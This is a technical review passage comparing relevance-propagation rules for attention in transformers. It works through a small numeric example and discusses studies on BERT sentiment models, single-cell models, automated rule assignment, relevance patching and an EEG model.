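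Suppose that token 2 attends to token 1 and to itself, and that queries, keys and values are single numbers. Token 2 has a query of 1, and the keys of tokens 1 and 2 are 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3) and 0. Because the query is 1, the scores equal the keys, and the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The values are 4 and −4, so the output is 3 − 1 = 2. Suppose also that the output's relevance is 2 and that there are no biases.

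The constant-attention rule gives 3 to token 1 and −1 to token 2. AttnLRP takes three steps:

1. The two values receive 1.5 and −0.5, and so do the two attention weights.
2. The weights' relevances sum to 1. The first score receives 1.10 · (1.5 − 0.75 · 1) = 0.82. The second score is zero and receives nothing.
3. The 0.82 divides equally between token 2's query and token 1's key, which get 0.41 each.

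Token 1 therefore gets 1.5 + 0.41 = 1.91, and token 2 gets −0.5 + 0.41 = −0.09. The next table adds gradient × input and how much the output drops when a token is removed in each of two ways.

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant attention | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| AttnLRP | 1.91 | −0.09 | 1.82 |
| Gradient × input | 4.65 | 0.65 | 5.30 |
| Output drop, token masked from attention | 6 | −2 | |
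| Output drop, token's vector set to zero | 4 | 0 | |

If the head cannot attend to a token, all the attention goes to the other one. The resulting drops of 6 and −2 are in exactly the same ratio as the relevances from the constant-attention rule. Setting a token's vector to zero instead removes its query, key and value together. Zeroing token 2 removes its negative value but also the query that favoured token 1, and the two effects cancel. AttnLRP comes much closer to the ratio of the drops from zeroing because it also gives token 2 almost no relevance, although its score for token 1 is only about half the drop. Even in one attention step, then, which rule gives the better proportions depends on how a token is removed.

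The AttnLRP total is 1.82 instead of 2 because the softmax step turned a relevance of 1 into 0.82. The softmax rule does not always conserve relevance locally, although You, Zeng and others describe the AttnLRP rules as doing so. The missing 0.18 belongs to the constant term of the Taylor expansion. Adding 1 to both scores would leave the attention weights unchanged, but the rule would then assign the scores relevances of 1.57 and −0.75 instead of 0.82 and 0.

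### Agreement with leave-one-out

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* that AttnLRP did better than constant attention in tests by AttnLRP's own developers, which inserted or deleted inputs in order of relevance. You and colleagues compared the two rules with leave-one-out scores. They used two versions of BERT-base, a language model with 12 blocks, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, one for the short sentences of the SST dataset and the other for the full reviews of IMDB. To get the leave-one-out scores, they masked one token at a time from attention and recorded the change in the predicted class's logit.

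The table gives the mean Pearson correlation r between relevance and leave-one-out scores, and ΔA, the difference between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant tokens first.

| Method | SST, r | SST, ΔA | IMDB, r | IMDB, ΔA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Constant attention | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
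| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, constant attention agreed far better with leave-one-out, but AttnLRP had a slightly higher ΔA. On IMDB, the correlations were almost equal and constant attention had the higher ΔA. Ranking tokens by their leave-one-out scores (last row) gave a lower ΔA than either LRP rule, and on IMDB less than half as much. In a long review, several words may express the same opinion, so removing one of them has much less effect than removing them all. Agreement with leave-one-out is therefore a poor guide to how well a map will do when many tokens are removed. Part of the difference on IMDB also comes from the units, since the removal test took out 16 neighbouring tokens at a time.

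You et al. attribute the low correlation of AttnLRP on SST to the softmax rule, for two reasons. First, a softmax with equal scores still produces equal, nonzero attention weights, and LRP can assign relevance to this default behaviour. Second, the Taylor expansion describes small changes in the scores, whereas removing a token can greatly change the attention weights.

To find where the rule did the most harm, they replaced AttnLRP with constant attention in some blocks but not others. The next table shows some of these mixtures, with block 1 nearest the input.

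| Blocks with constant attention | SST, r | SST, ΔA | IMDB, r | IMDB, ΔA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 1–6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
| 1–9 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 6.41 |
| 11–12 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
| 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 2–12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
| all | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, most of the gain in correlation came from the middle and later blocks, as You et al. conclude. Changing only blocks 7–12 gave a slightly higher correlation than changing all twelve. The SST results alone would support a composite that varies the attention rule by depth, but the pattern for correlation was nearly the reverse on IMDB. There, the highest correlations came from changing the earlier blocks, and changing the last two blocks lowered the correlation to 0.20 but raised ΔA.

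The best ΔA on SST, 0.98, came from keeping AttnLRP in the first block only. You et al. tried many mixtures on the same data and published no error bars, so this score may be due to chance. They also scaled the scores in each map to sum to one. This could have affected the correlations, because if a map's original total is negative, the scaling reverses the sign of every score in it and therefore the sign of its correlation.

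### A product can have two explanations

You et al. also show that AttnLRP is not implementation invariant. For example, a network can compute the product of 2, 3 and 4 as (2 · 3) · 4 or as 2 · (3 · 4). Splitting relevance equally at each multiplication gives the factors 6, 6 and 12 in the first case, but 12, 6 and 6 in the second. In both cases, setting any one factor to zero lowers the output by the full 24.

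The same problem can arise in attention without a softmax, where a network can multiply queries by keys first or keys by values first. You et al. trained such a model to recognise handwritten digits and explained it in both forms. The two forms compute the same function, but their AttnLRP maps had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. Integrated Gradients gave identical maps for both forms, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so invariance to the form did not make the maps accurate.

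Ordinary attention has a softmax between the two products, which prevents this reordering. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much the choice of implementation matters in BERT. As a possible remedy, You and colleagues suggest treating larger parts of the attention layer as one unit, as canonization does when it merges batch normalisation with a convolution. They have not developed or tested such a rule.

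### Three models of single cells

*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* compares the two attention rules on three models that identify a cell's type from its gene activity. Two of the models, based on the language models Pythia-410M and Gemma2-2B, take each cell as a list of gene names in order of activity. The third, scGPT, represents each gene as a vector that combines its name and activity. LRP explains the logits of a linear classifier on top of each model.

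| Method | Pythia-410M, ΔA | Gemma2-2B, ΔA | scGPT, ΔA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant attention | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| AttnLRP | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient × input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |

AttnLRP scored 7% higher than constant attention on Pythia-410M and 4% higher on scGPT, while constant attention scored 15% higher on Gemma2-2B. Both scored far higher than gradient × input. The researchers chose their rules using this same test and published no uncertainty for the differences, so the small differences between the two rules may not recur in another test. Their large lead over gradient × input is much less likely to result from picking the better of two rules.

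The rules in the composite for Gemma2-2B also do not follow from one principle. The composite uses the half rule for the gated products in the MLP but gives all the relevance of the attention product to the values. Pahde and colleagues likewise assigned no relevance to the gates in EfficientNet. Conservation allows either choice, so the user decides whether a factor counts as evidence or only as a switch.

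The attention rule hardly matters for some purposes. The study's second task used scGPT attached to another transformer to predict how turning a gene up or down changes the others. In the added transformer, AttnLRP and constant attention gave gene rankings with a correlation of 0.999 when relevance went to genes in the same cell, and 0.946 when it covered all the cells processed together.

### Assigning rules automatically

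Models are built from a limited set of operations, so a program can look up a rule for each operation and users don't have to configure each model. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) presents DynamicLRP, which does this by following the computation graph, the record of operations that deep learning libraries keep to calculate gradients. DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operations, which covered 31,440 of the 31,465 steps in 15 models for images, text and sound.

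The graph doesn't always contain the values LRP needs. For example, the gradient of a + b is 1 for both inputs, so the library doesn't need to store a and b, but LRP needs them to split the relevance. DynamicLRP postpones the split until it finds stored values further down the graph from which it can reconstruct a and b.

High coverage means that a rule exists for almost every step, but the rule may not be a good one. For additions, Lee and Millan Arias propose splitting relevance in proportion to the absolute size of the inputs. If 3 and −1 add up to 2, a relevance of 2 is split into 1.5 and 0.5, while LRP-0 would give 3 and −1. Bach and colleagues had criticised this kind of split. The rule for additions matters in a transformer because every block contains skip connections that end in additions.

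On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP and the existing AttnLRP software both had a ΔA of 1.46, compared with 0.10 for Integrated Gradients and about zero for gradient × input. The DynamicLRP version sent relevance only through the final product in each attention layer and skipped the softmax. The tie could mean that the softmax rule adds little for images, but only if the AttnLRP software applied that rule. This is unclear, because Lee and Millan Arias describe their settings as an imitation of AttnLRP's. If the AttnLRP software also skipped the softmax, they compared two implementations of the same rule. They also name different image sets in the text and in the table captions.

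They also report results on SQuADv2, a dataset for finding the answer to a question in a passage. The token with the highest relevance was inside the correct answer for 93.7% of examples with RoBERTa-large and 95.1% with Flan-T5-large. They cite a result of 94% from AttnLRP's developers on the same kind of test. Only the Flan-T5 run used AttnLRP rules, and the models and scoring differed, so these results can't be used to rank the attention rules. The test also gives higher scores to maps that mark the answer itself than to maps that show how the model found it.

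### Checks by intervention

Tests that delete words can give a model unnatural input. Activation patching avoids this by running a language model on two similar prompts and copying the activation of one internal component from the second run into the first. The change in the output shows how much that component mattered. Patching every component takes many runs, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates the effect by multiplying the difference in activation by the gradient.

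Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replaced the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. If a component has activation a and relevance R = a · ρ, their estimate of the effect is

(a_patch − a_original) · ρ

This method is called relevance patching, or RelP. It uses LRP rules like those listed above and treats attention weights as constants. It was tested on 100 prompts in which two people go somewhere, one gives an object to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Each prompt was paired with a version that swapped the two people's roles, and the measure was the difference between the logits of the two names.

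On eight language models with up to 7 billion parameters, relevance patching agreed better with actual patching than attribution patching did, especially for MLP outputs and for the vectors that skip connections carry between blocks. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.956 for relevance patching and 0.006 for attribution patching. Changing an MLP output also changes the attention weights in later blocks, which the constant-attention rule ignores. The high correlation suggests that this indirect effect was small in the sentences tested, or at least roughly proportional to the direct effect. The experiment compared a whole set of rules with the gradient, so it doesn't separate the attention rule's contribution from that of the rules for normalisation and activation functions.

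In *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026) combined transformer rules with a more traditional composite to explain LaBraM, a model of electrical signals from the scalp that has convolutional layers below 12 attention blocks. They used ready-made attention-aware rules in the transformer, LRP-γ with γ = 0.25 in the early convolutional layers, and the w² rule at the input. The rules therefore changed with depth where the architecture changed, while within the transformer they depended on the operation.

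For a model trained to detect heartbeats, all the relevance went to the electrode closest to the heart, where the heart's signal should be strongest. In a task on real and imagined hand movements, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues removed channels in order of relevance and measured how far, on average, the logit moved towards the opposite decision. The score was 0.804 for LRP, 0.340 for gradient × input and 0.052 for a random order. This test covered only the best of five training runs, and the scores varied widely between the 596 samples.

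The maps also suggested that successful models relied on electrodes near brain areas linked to eye and face movements rather than hand movements. When models were retrained without these electrodes, median accuracy over 20 training runs fell from 73.6% to 53.0%, close to chance. This supports the maps' indication of which signals were useful, although the retrained models may use different evidence from the models that LRP explained. The study did not include the other attention rule.

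### What could reconcile the findings

The choice of measure explains part of the conflict. With the same model and the same SST sentences, constant attention did best on agreement with leave-one-out, while AttnLRP did best on ΔA. The map a user needs depends on whether they want to know what happens if one word disappears or to find a group of words that together determine the answer.

The method of removing inputs may explain more. You et al. masked tokens from attention, and in the two-token example this favoured the constant-attention rule. Replacing a token's whole vector also changes its query, and in the same example the proportions of the resulting drops favoured AttnLRP. Later blocks in a full model complicate both results, so the example shows only that the removal method can reverse the ranking.

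How the rules compare also depends on the model and the task. On the same measure, the rules ranked differently for Pythia-410M and Gemma2-2B, which differ in size, training and MLP structure. Within one architecture, treating attention as constant gave much better agreement with leave-one-out on short sentences, but almost no improvement on long reviews. No simple property, such as whether a model reads in one direction or both, separates the cases in which each rule did better.

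The disagreement is also about what counts as a contribution. Treating attention weights as constant assigns relevance only to the tokens that supplied the information, while AttnLRP also assigns it to the tokens that determined where the head attended. To find out which view better describes a given model, one could compare the two rules while keeping all other rules the same, removing tokens both by masking them and by replacing their vectors. The final comparison could use new inputs.
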